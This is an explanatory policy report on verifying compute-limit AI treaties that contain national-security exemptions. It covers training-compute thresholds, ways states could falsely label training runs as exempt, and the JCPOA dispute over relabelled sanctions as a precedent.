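# Verifying compute-limit agreements that contain national-security exemptions

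## What does a compute limit restrict, and what does a national-security exemption remove?

A compute-limit agreement is a proposed type of treaty under which states would cap the computing power ("compute") that anyone in their jurisdiction may use to train artificial intelligence. Training creates or changes an AI model, while inference runs a finished one. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps it takes. States that signed such an agreement would probably want to exempt some activities on national-security grounds. An exemption would make compliance harder to verify, because a state could avoid checks on a civilian training project by labeling it military. The main precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), whose parties disagreed about which US sanctions and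 which Iranian military work counted as "non-nuclear".

No compute limit between states is in force. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without details of content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*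 reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

### Why compute, and what a limit can count

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before it is trained, so they propose limiting compute as "an available proxy". Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a full treaty text with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

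The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives technical reasons for choosing this proxy. The most advanced models need huge amounts of compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are physical, so observers can detect large collections of them and suppliers can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Compute is also measurable, and few firms control the chip supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

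However, training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore assumes that a cap on training compute would not by itself halt AI progress, even one set below the level developers now commonly use. To address algorithmic progress, Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better algorithms and letting a technical body adjust the thresholds.

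An agreement can count compute in three ways. It can count the operations in a training run, which is the figure most closely tied to what the resulting model can do. But a run leaves behind little more than a file of numbers, so an inspector has to watch it happen or reconstruct it from records. An agreement can instead count a state's stock of chips. Chips have serial numbers and a narrow supply chain, and counting them gives a fair idea of what a state could train, but doesn't show what it is training now. Or an agreement can count the capacity of the chips connected at one site. Large training runs need thousands of chips working together, and big sites are conspicuous. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites down to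 about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft combines all three counts.

| What the draft counts | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a new training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Size of a new training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
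| Size of a new training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Capacity of a connected cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Stock of chips in such clusters | All | Entry in a register, with an update at least every 90 days |

The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A defence ministry that wanted to train its own general-purpose model to a modern standard would therefore probably fall under the ban and need an exemption.

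Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP fall below the ban but are closely overseen. Before a run can start, the state must give the technical body a report that includes all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must each approve the run in writing. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. They may not take data or storage devices away.

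The figure of 16 chips follows from the other thresholds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, in a low-precision number format that suits AI work, they perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, which is impractically slow. To stop people from passing off a larger cluster as several small ones, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same task.

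At a large site with 100,000 H100s, under the same assumptions, a run reaches 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. So outside the monitored facilities, a shortage of hardware prevents prohibited runs. Inside them, operators have enough hardware, and only inspectors and instruments can stop them. It therefore matters a great deal whether an exemption only allows a state to do otherwise prohibited training or also allows it to restrict inspections.

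### Exempt uses and exempt measures

"National-security exemption" can refer to two different permissions. One is an exempt use, which is a state's own activity that the agreement does not limit. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use 5×10^24 FLOP to train a model on intercepted communications. The MIRI draft would forbid this training run, but an agreement that exempts military and intelligence computing would allow it.

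An exempt measure is an action against another party that the agreement still permits. Scher and colleagues use access to chips as an incentive to join, with a presumption of approval for sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. If the agreement still let one member block chip sales to another on security grounds, the block would be an exempt measure. The United States already takes such steps outside any treaty. Most recently, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

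The two permissions require different evidence. To test a claim of exempt use, the other parties need to know what is happening inside the claimant's facilities, and the claimant can deny them access. An exempt measure is usually public, because a sanction or an export ban has to be announced to work, so the parties argue about the reason for it.

Exemptions also differ in how much they remove. The narrowest kind, found in Article IV of the MIRI draft, lifts the compute ceiling but leaves every other duty in place. The technical body may authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP, under its own oversight, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe. The United States and China can each veto the decision. Claimants cannot exempt themselves, and inspections continue. The listed uses do not include military work. Elsewhere,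 the draft changes procedures for security reasons. A state may move chips in an emergency and notify the technical body afterwards, and inspectors use different methods at facilities that are sensitive for national security.

A wider exemption would remove the duty to report the run, and an even wider one would take the whole facility off the register. If the facility were off the register, the other parties could no longer see the run or count the state's chips, so they could not tell how much capacity the exemption covered.

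### Why states ask for exemptions

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is sharpest where even basic facts, such as a data centre's location or computing capacity, could reveal something of strategic value. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also see the training data, which for a military model might include satellite images, intercepted messages or the performance of weapons. Scher and colleagues foresee this and list classified data among the contents that logging and supervised access should protect from unauthorised disclosure, but a foreign inspector with authorised access would still see them. Secrecy is an argument against inspection, so a state could consistently accept a ceiling on its military runs while refusing to let a rival's officials watch them, although the other parties could not then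 check that it was keeping its promise.

Deterrence is also a reason for states to resist the ceiling. Governments that expect AI to affect the outcome of a war or a cyberattack will not readily accept a cap on their own military models. In November 2026, Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Militaries would also have a reason to object to the MIRI draft, which gathers chips into a limited number of declared sites, partly so that the other parties could disable them more easily if their owner broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage,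 but a military would see the declared sites as potential targets and want its own computers kept out of them.

States also fear that a rival will cheat, or that a country outside the agreement will catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that if states volunteered their chips for monitoring, China would assume that the United States was hiding some, and vice versa. An exempt military programme protects a state from being the only one to comply, but it also gives the other side a new reason for suspicion. A right to withdraw is an alternative. Finke recommends a clause that allows withdrawal for extraordinary events with four months' notice. He has in mind a non-signatory that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has completed a frontier facility. This clause would address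 the fear of falling behind while the limit still binds everyone in the meantime. It works less well against a signatory that cheats in secret, because the others have to discover the violation before they can respond.

It is hard to predict how much exemption states would insist on. Finke notes that parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspections they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive, and he attributes this to their strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. He expects governments with a comparable fear of AI to care less about preserving sovereignty, but he warns that an agreement that preserves too little of it makes violations more likely. Governments show little sign of such fear yet, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

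### How existing AI rules word the exclusion

Legislators and diplomats have already written security exclusions into AI laws and treaties, but these regulate safety and human rights and do not cap compute. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the closest to a compute-limit agreement because it contains a compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is ten times the MIRI ceiling, and a provider that crosses it may still train and sell the model.

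Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems insofar as they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion mentions only systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the working product built on it. The exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", so the omission of models from Article 2(3) may well be legally significant. If so, a company that sells a general-purpose model above the threshold keeps its duties under the Act even when a defence ministry is one of its customers.

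That reading has limited practical reach because the duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and a model that an army trains and keeps for its own use may never be placed on that market. Article 2(3) also does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work, and a government could argue that this protects its models too.

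Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act covers a system that a provider markets for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that someone uses for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, and that user must make sure the system complies. It does not cover an army's use of a civilian system. The status of the same software can therefore change with each user. That is manageable for a law about products, but a compute limit applies during training, when a general-purpose model has no users and its purposes may be undecided.

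The Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU) opened for signature in September 2024, has a broader exemption than the EU Act. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. It also lets a party exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human-rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. "Related to" is a far looser test than the EU Act's "exclusively". A project with both a commercial and a security purpose would ordinarily remain under the EU Act, but a party to the convention could exempt it by citing the security purpose alone, and Article 3 names no body to examine that claim.

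## How can a false exemption claim defeat the limit?

A state can declare a data centre, count its chips honestly and even announce a training run, yet still evade the limit by falsely claiming that the run is exempt. The other parties may know everything about the hardware and still be unable to show a violation, because the dispute is about the purpose of the work. Such a claim is a pretextual label, meaning that the state gives one purpose to escape an obligation while pursuing another. The harm depends mainly on how much compute the exemption covers.

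### What an exempt tenth could train

In a hypothetical example, a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and labels 100,000 of them "national security". Inspectors confirm that the other 900,000 obey the limit. If each exempt chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the exempt chips together perform about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day. They would pass the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. They would pass a much looser ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 29 days.

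| Exempt chips | Share of declared stock | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP | Time to pass 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 10% | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 20% | 3.5 hours | 14 days |

The MIRI draft's own calculations assume a faster rate of 10^15 operations a second, which would shorten every time in the table by 60%.

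The real limit for this state is the number of exempt chips multiplied by how long it is willing to run them. In a year, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, more than twelve times the looser ceiling. If the exemption has no cap, the state can also move more chips into it at any time, and the written ceiling then applies only to projects the state chooses not to relabel. To keep a year of exempt work below 10^26 FLOP, the agreement would have to cap the exemption at about 7,900 chips, less than 1% of the declared stock. The MIRI ceiling would require a cap of 79 chips.

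Falsely exempting a tenth of a state's chips can also undermine more than a tenth of the limit. Training produces a file, which the state can copy to its other 900,000 chips and run there, unless the agreement also restricts inference. The exempted chips could therefore supply the whole country with a model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

An exemption from inspection also undermines a promising method of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets others check the entries, to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. At the rate assumed here, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and the 100,000 exempt chips provide 72 million every 30 days. Even if the state accounted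 perfectly for every other chip, its partners could not rule out one such run a month.

### Routes around the limit

The simplest way to defeat the limit is to call a commercial training run military. If a company plans to train its next general-purpose model above the limit, its government can declare the run a defence project, perhaps after signing a small contract with the company to make the claim more plausible. The company would use the same chips and much the same code and data for a real defence project, so an inspector who saw all of them might still not know whom the model was for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved run unnoticed, but that helps little when the state has already announced the run and maintains that it needs no approval.

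Governments have had the same difficulty with export controls. US licences for chip sales to China require the exporter to identify and document the eventual users, yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verifying intent inside China as "structurally very difficult". The claimant's domestic law may not offer much evidence either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that many countries exclude defence from their AI laws and often govern it through unpublished rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists, so a rival would struggle to find out whether a defence ministry had put the project through any real approval procedure.

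A state can also mix exempt and non-exempt work in an exempt facility. Half the chips at a site might analyse satellite images for the army while the other half train a commercial model. The state can then truthfully say that the site does secret military work, which gives it a respectable reason to refuse entry. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use would give a rough count of its operations. But a site total does not show how the chips are divided between the army and the company. To detect an unauthorised run during a visit, inspectors would probably also need chips that log their own activity, and the army would have good grounds for withholding those logs. The division can also change from week to week, so even a truthful account of it would soon be out of date.

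A state could also train a model under the exemption and move it into civilian use afterwards. The exemption claim may have been honest when the ministry made it. The abuse occurs months later, when a company receives the model file, after the regulated training run has ended. Copying the file uses almost no compute, so a limit on training may not cover the transfer.

Tracing the model would be hard too. In a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider this much harder to track than the Huawei telecoms equipment that the United States has spent billions of dollars removing. The committees were examining models that developers had published openly. A model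 moved quietly out of a defence ministry would leave even fewer records.

A ministry could pass on an exempt model's capabilities without sharing the model file. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than building the stronger one. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers linked to the military use the technique widely. In one case, a military intelligence unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Distillation works just as well from a military model to a civilian one. A ministry could keep its exempt model to itself and let companies sell smaller models distilled from it,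 each trained with less compute than the limit.

The exempt category can also grow year by year. A government might start with weapons and intelligence, then add border control, then the protection of power grids, then medical research in case of a biological attack. Each addition is defensible and none is an obvious breach, so a partner that accepted the last one will find it awkward to object to the next. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) identifies a similar weakness in US security policy. It argues that because "AI weaponization" has no settled definition, officials can easily renegotiate compute thresholds as domestic priorities shift, and security policy becomes a contest over industrial advantage. The exemption can grow even if its definition stays the same. If an agreement exempts a tenth of each state's chips, a state that doubles its stock also doubles its exempt chips.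 In the worked example, this cuts the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP from 29 days to 14.

A government can abuse exempt measures in a similar way, by lifting a restriction and then re-imposing it on a new legal ground. Members of an agreement might end their bans on selling chips to one another, and a year later one of them might bring back the same ban, citing cyberattacks or human rights. The parties to the Iran nuclear deal had this kind of dispute over relabelled sanctions. The other side would have to prove that the official justification is a pretext, which is hard if the cyberattacks are real. Even if the objection succeeds, the government may be able to justify the ban under another law.

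A recent American dispute shows how two legal grounds can support one restriction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation was made under two different laws, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. But in September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The case involved no treaty, but a state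 that challenged a revived chip ban could likewise win on one law and still face the ban under another.

### The same models serve companies and armies

A claim that a commercial run was military is hard to dismiss because armies and companies increasingly use the same models. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) observes that most of the interesting advances in AI happen in the commercial sector and that militaries then adapt them. Satellite navigation, by contrast, spread from defence to consumers.

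In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to work on national-security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). It has since built GenAI.mil, a portal intended for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon advertised its version of ChatGPT as "a familiar commercial experience" and expects staff to use it for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy and logistics. Commercial models also run on the military's classified systems, including Maven, which Palantir supplies.

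Military versions differ from the public ones in how often they refuse requests and in their contract terms, but both differences arise after the large training run that a compute limit would restrict. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI's contracts forbid the Pentagon to use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Contract terms take no compute, and changing how often a model refuses requests usually takes little. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China estimate that anyone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few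 thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The Chinese evidence comes mainly from military procurement notices that the same committees examined. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them. In October 2024 the military asked for the GLM models of Zhipu, a Beijing company, to run on a military office network. In May 2026 it sought comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax to develop software on an internal network. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range that would support "intelligent attack", and DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The notices are good evidence that the Chinese military regards ordinary commercial models as suitable for its work, although they record what it wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which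 it had used DeepSeek.

Two of those model families also have well-documented civilian users in the United States. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support. Cursor, a coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Qwen could therefore support both Airbnb's customer service and a Chinese military command system without Alibaba needing a separate large training run for each.

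Under wording as loose as the Council of Europe's, China could cite the procurement notices to exempt the next Qwen, and the United States could cite GenAI.mil to exempt the next ChatGPT, without either government lying.

A label that depends on the customers can also stop being true. The Pentagon ran Claude on classified systems before its dispute with Anthropic, but had stopped using it by November 2026. Meanwhile, about 500 federal, state and local government organisations were using it, by Anthropic's count, as reported in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). If the United States had exempted Claude's training because the Pentagon was a customer, the reason for the exemption would have disappeared within the year, but the model would still exist.

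### Bad faith, vagueness and dual use

When a party doubts an exemption claim, the claim may be a lie, the rule may be unclear, or the project may have both exempt and non-exempt purposes. The right response depends on which of these is true.

A claimant acting in bad faith knows that its project is commercial. A tighter definition will not stop it, because it would misdescribe the project under any definition. The other parties need evidence that contradicts the stated purpose, and a penalty to impose once they have it. A sales plan that predates the military label would be good evidence, as would accounts showing that the defence ministry paid 1% of the costs. A project that was commercial until it reached the ceiling and military from then on also deserves suspicion. Even so, the Anthropic litigation suggests that motives are hard to establish. The company called the Pentagon's action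 retaliation, the government called it a security measure, and American courts sided with different parties even with access to domestic evidence.

In an honest disagreement, the parties agree on the facts but interpret the category differently. For example, one government may count defending hospitals against hackers as national security while another regards it as ordinary IT work. Penalties would be unfair here, and would probably make both governments disclose less next time. The parties would do better to settle the category's meaning beforehand, through definitions, agreed examples or a ruling before each doubtful run starts.

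Gupta and Reddie propose to define AI weaponization by intent and capability, with reference to a system's effects and to international humanitarian law. This definition may work for judging a finished weapon, but it suits a compute limit less well because nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain before training, and a dishonest claimant would misstate its intent. An agreed list of exempt projects would be easier to apply, but the parties would have to keep updating it, and those updates could expand the category.

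Genuine dual use is the hardest of the three to deal with, because both labels are true even when the parties agree on every fact and definition. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) explains that research into computer vision or language processing advances civilian and military applications together. A single finished model can also serve both purposes. The Ploughshares Monitor describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours.

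More evidence about purpose cannot resolve such a case, so the agreement needs a rule for projects that fit both labels. It could limit every run with any civilian use. Armies would then have to do without commercial models above the ceiling or train separate ones at great expense. Most defence ministries would resist this, and training separate models might increase total training. The agreement could instead exempt mixed runs but cap the compute that each state may use for them. A state that falsely labelled a run would then gain only a share of a fixed allowance, though the arithmetic above suggests that the allowance would have to be very small to preserve the limit.

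A state acting in bad faith will say that the rule was unclear or that the project had both military and civilian purposes. Its partners can test either excuse by offering a remedy that fits it. A government that sincerely found the wording vague should welcome a clearer definition, and one whose project is mainly military should be able to promise that no company will sell the resulting model. Refusal would not prove bad faith, because a government may have secrets to protect, but each offer it rejects makes its claim harder to believe.

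## Why did the parties to the Iran nuclear deal disagree about which sanctions were exempt?

In 2015 the United States promised to lift a long list of sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal, known as the JCPOA. The two countries never settled what would happen if the United States later penalised the same bank or oil company for a different reason. Iran came to see such penalties as the old sanctions under a new name. The United States considered them exempt, replying that the JCPOA had never protected Iran from penalties for terrorism, missile development or human-rights abuses.

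### The sanctions the United States agreed to lift

Iran made the deal with Britain, France, Germany, the EU, the United States, Russia and China, known together as the E3/EU+3. Their *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) promises relief from "nuclear-related" sanctions but lists them instead of defining the term. The list takes up most of *Annex II*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), in which the United States declares the list of its own nuclear-related sanctions "full and complete".

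Many of the sanctions that the United States agreed to lift had no technical link to reactors or centrifuges. They covered trade in Iranian oil, gold, metals and car parts, along with shipping, insurance and banking. The United States also agreed to remove named companies from its main sanctions blacklist, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. Many of these sanctions counted as nuclear-related because of their purpose. The Obama administration sanctioned Iran's central bank in February 2012 to push Tehran into negotiating nuclear limits, according to The Iran Primer (2021), a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace. Most of the relief concerned secondary sanctions, which apply to foreigners who do business with Iran. Americans remained barred from most such business.

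The Western parties also differed over which sanctions were nuclear-related. The EU's list of nuclear-related sanctions in Annex II includes its arms embargo and its measures against people and companies involved in Iran's ballistic missiles, all of which it would lift later. The United States treated missile sanctions as a separate matter that it could keep and extend.

Several paragraphs of the deal limited what the United States could do afterwards, each with a qualification.

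| Paragraph | What the United States promised | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | To consult Iran about any other nuclear-related sanction that blocks the relief | It acts only if it agrees that lifting the sanction is appropriate |
| 26 | Not to re-impose listed sanctions or add nuclear-related ones, and to make "best efforts" to protect Iran's full benefit | The promise not to re-impose binds the administration, within the separate powers of president and Congress |
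| 28 | Not to replace lifted sanctions with discriminatory regulations or procedures | None stated |
| 29 | Not to adopt policies against normal trade with Iran | The policy must be "specifically intended" to do direct harm and must conflict with the deal |
| 30 | Not to punish anyone for business that the deal permits | The business must comply with other laws in force |

No paragraph of the deal lists the grounds on which the United States could still impose sanctions. The best textual support for the U.S. position is a footnote to Annex II, under which the sanctions relief does not cover transactions with anyone on the SDN List and does not affect sanctions under laws that the annex leaves out. In the U.S. State Department's *Briefing with Senior State Department Official on Recent U.S. Engagement in Vienna* (2021), held on 9 April, the official named terrorism, human rights and ballistic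 missiles as permitted grounds and said American negotiators had made this clear in 2015. Dubowitz (2016), an opponent of the deal who led the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, read it the same way. In *Congressional Testimony*, he told senators that the deal did not rule out non-nuclear sanctions and that Obama officials had pledged to keep enforcing them.

The parties disagreed about targets that could be sanctioned on several grounds at once. Suppose that an Indian refinery buys crude from the National Iranian Oil Company (NIOC) and pays through Iran's central bank. From January 2016 it could do so without risking US penalties. If the US Treasury then puts NIOC back on the SDN List as a funder of terrorism, the footnote excludes the purchase from sanctions relief, and the refinery will probably stop buying. If Iran then rightly complains that it has lost the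 oil sales for which it gave up centrifuges, the United States can truthfully reply that it has re-imposed none of the sanctions listed in the deal.

The negotiators seem to have foreseen part of this problem for NIOC. Another footnote provides that taking the company off the SDN List "will include resolution of related designations and determinations". Iran could reasonably conclude that the United States had agreed to remove every existing ground for sanctioning NIOC. The footnote does not mention new findings about the company's later conduct.

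### The dispute procedure

In paragraphs 36 and 37, the E3/EU+3 and Iran set out how a party could pursue a complaint:

1. The complaint goes to the Joint Commission, on which every party sits. The Commission has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any party may then refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. At the same time, or instead, either side of the dispute may ask for a three-member Advisory Board. Each side appoints one member, the third is independent, and the Board gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days.
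3. If the dispute remains unresolved, the Commission considers the Board's opinion for up to five days.
4. A complainant that still sees "significant non-performance" may stop performing its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or do both.
5. The Security Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If it adopts none within 30 days, the old UN sanctions return.

The parties can extend the early stages by consensus. Without extensions, a complaint can bring back the UN sanctions in 65 days. This return of sanctions is known as snapback. Because the Security Council votes on whether to continue the relief, a permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution, and no other member can stop their return.

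The dispute procedure gave Iran little help against a sanction relabelled as a terrorism measure. If Iran took a complaint all the way to the Security Council, UN sanctions on Iran would probably return. Its only other remedy was to stop observing the nuclear limits. No one involved in the procedure could give a binding ruling on whether a terrorism label was genuine. Under EEAS's *Annex IV*, the Joint Commission could "review and decide" on proposed nuclear-related transfers to Iran, but it could only "review and consult" on problems with sanctions relief.

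### Missile sanctions and the US withdrawal

The United States first used the exemption one day after the sanctions relief took effect. On 16 January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken the required nuclear steps, and the listed sanctions ended. On 17 January the Treasury blacklisted 11 people and companies for supporting Iran's ballistic-missile programme, which had test-fired a missile the previous October. Iran called the new sanctions illegitimate, but they do not look like a pretext. They targeted procurement networks, not the main banks and oil companies, and the administration that issued them had negotiated the deal and wanted it to last.

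The parties next disagreed about the Iran Sanctions Act, a 1996 law due to expire at the end of 2016. Annex II cites several of the act's provisions among the sanctions to be lifted. In December 2016 Congress renewed the act for ten years, and Barack Obama let the renewal become law without his signature. Iran called the renewal a breach and complained to the Joint Commission. The administration answered that it was still waiving the relevant sanctions, so nothing had changed for anyone trading with Iran.

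The American answer fits the text better. Annex II required the United States to "cease the application" of the listed sanctions at once, but the plan left the repeal of the underlying laws until years later. Still, Iran had reason to object to the renewal of a law that would otherwise have lapsed, since renewal left sanctions ready for a future president to use. Iran still held this grievance in April 2021, when Eurasia Review's *Iran Says All US Sanctions Must End, Not Just JCPOA-Related Ones* reported that an unnamed source close to the talks had demanded an end to the act's sanctions.

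Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that in July 2017 the Trump administration announced more missile sanctions hours after acknowledging that Iran was complying with the deal. At the Joint Commission's meeting in Vienna that Friday, Iran's lead negotiator, Abbas Araqchi, listed what he regarded as American violations. He accused the United States of trying to scare foreign companies away from Iran, which, if true, would have been the kind of policy that paragraph 29 forbids. Araqchi said afterwards that all the members had agreed the deal must survive, but he did not report any finding on the sanctions.

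Because the United States had acknowledged that Iran was keeping its nuclear promises, it could defend the sanctions only by pointing to Iran's missiles. That defense was more credible because the United States had also imposed missile sanctions under Obama. But Trump had called the deal the worst ever and had promised to tear it up, so Iran had more reason than in 2016 to suspect that the sanctions were an attack on the deal itself.

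Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, notes that Iran was complying at the time. In November his administration restored the sanctions that the United States had lifted in 2016. It did so openly, so it did not need to argue that any of them were exempt. The sanctions' labels became important again when American politicians began to talk about rejoining the deal.

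### The "sanctions wall"

In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration sanctioned several major Iranian institutions again, on grounds the JCPOA did not cover. The Iran Primer gives the history of each. All five institutions in the table gained sanctions relief in January 2016 and lost it in November 2018.

| Institution | Original ground | Ground added later |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Pressure to negotiate nuclear limits (2012) | Funding terrorism (September 2019) |
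| NIOC | Proliferation, through support for the Revolutionary Guards (2012) | Funding terrorism through the Revolutionary Guards (October 2020) |
| National Petrochemical Company | Pressure to curb nuclear and missile work (2010) | Control by the oil ministry, which raised money for the Guards (October 2020) |
| National Iranian Tanker Company | Helping Iran evade sanctions (2012) | Funding terrorism, including work with Hezbollah on oil shipments to Syria (October 2020) |
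| Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines | Carrying cargo for weapons programmes (2008) | Carrying material for missiles (December 2019) |

The Quds Force, which works with allied militias abroad, is part of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The United States accused the National Iranian Oil Company (NIOC) of supporting the Guards in 2012 and the Quds Force in 2020. It treated the alleged support as a proliferation matter the first time and as terrorism the second.

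The restored nuclear sanctions had already cut these institutions off from most foreign business when the terrorism designations came. The designations therefore added little immediate pressure, though counterterrorism sanctions carry harsher restrictions. Their main effect would come if a later president lifted the nuclear sanctions and foreign banks found that the terrorism sanctions still applied.

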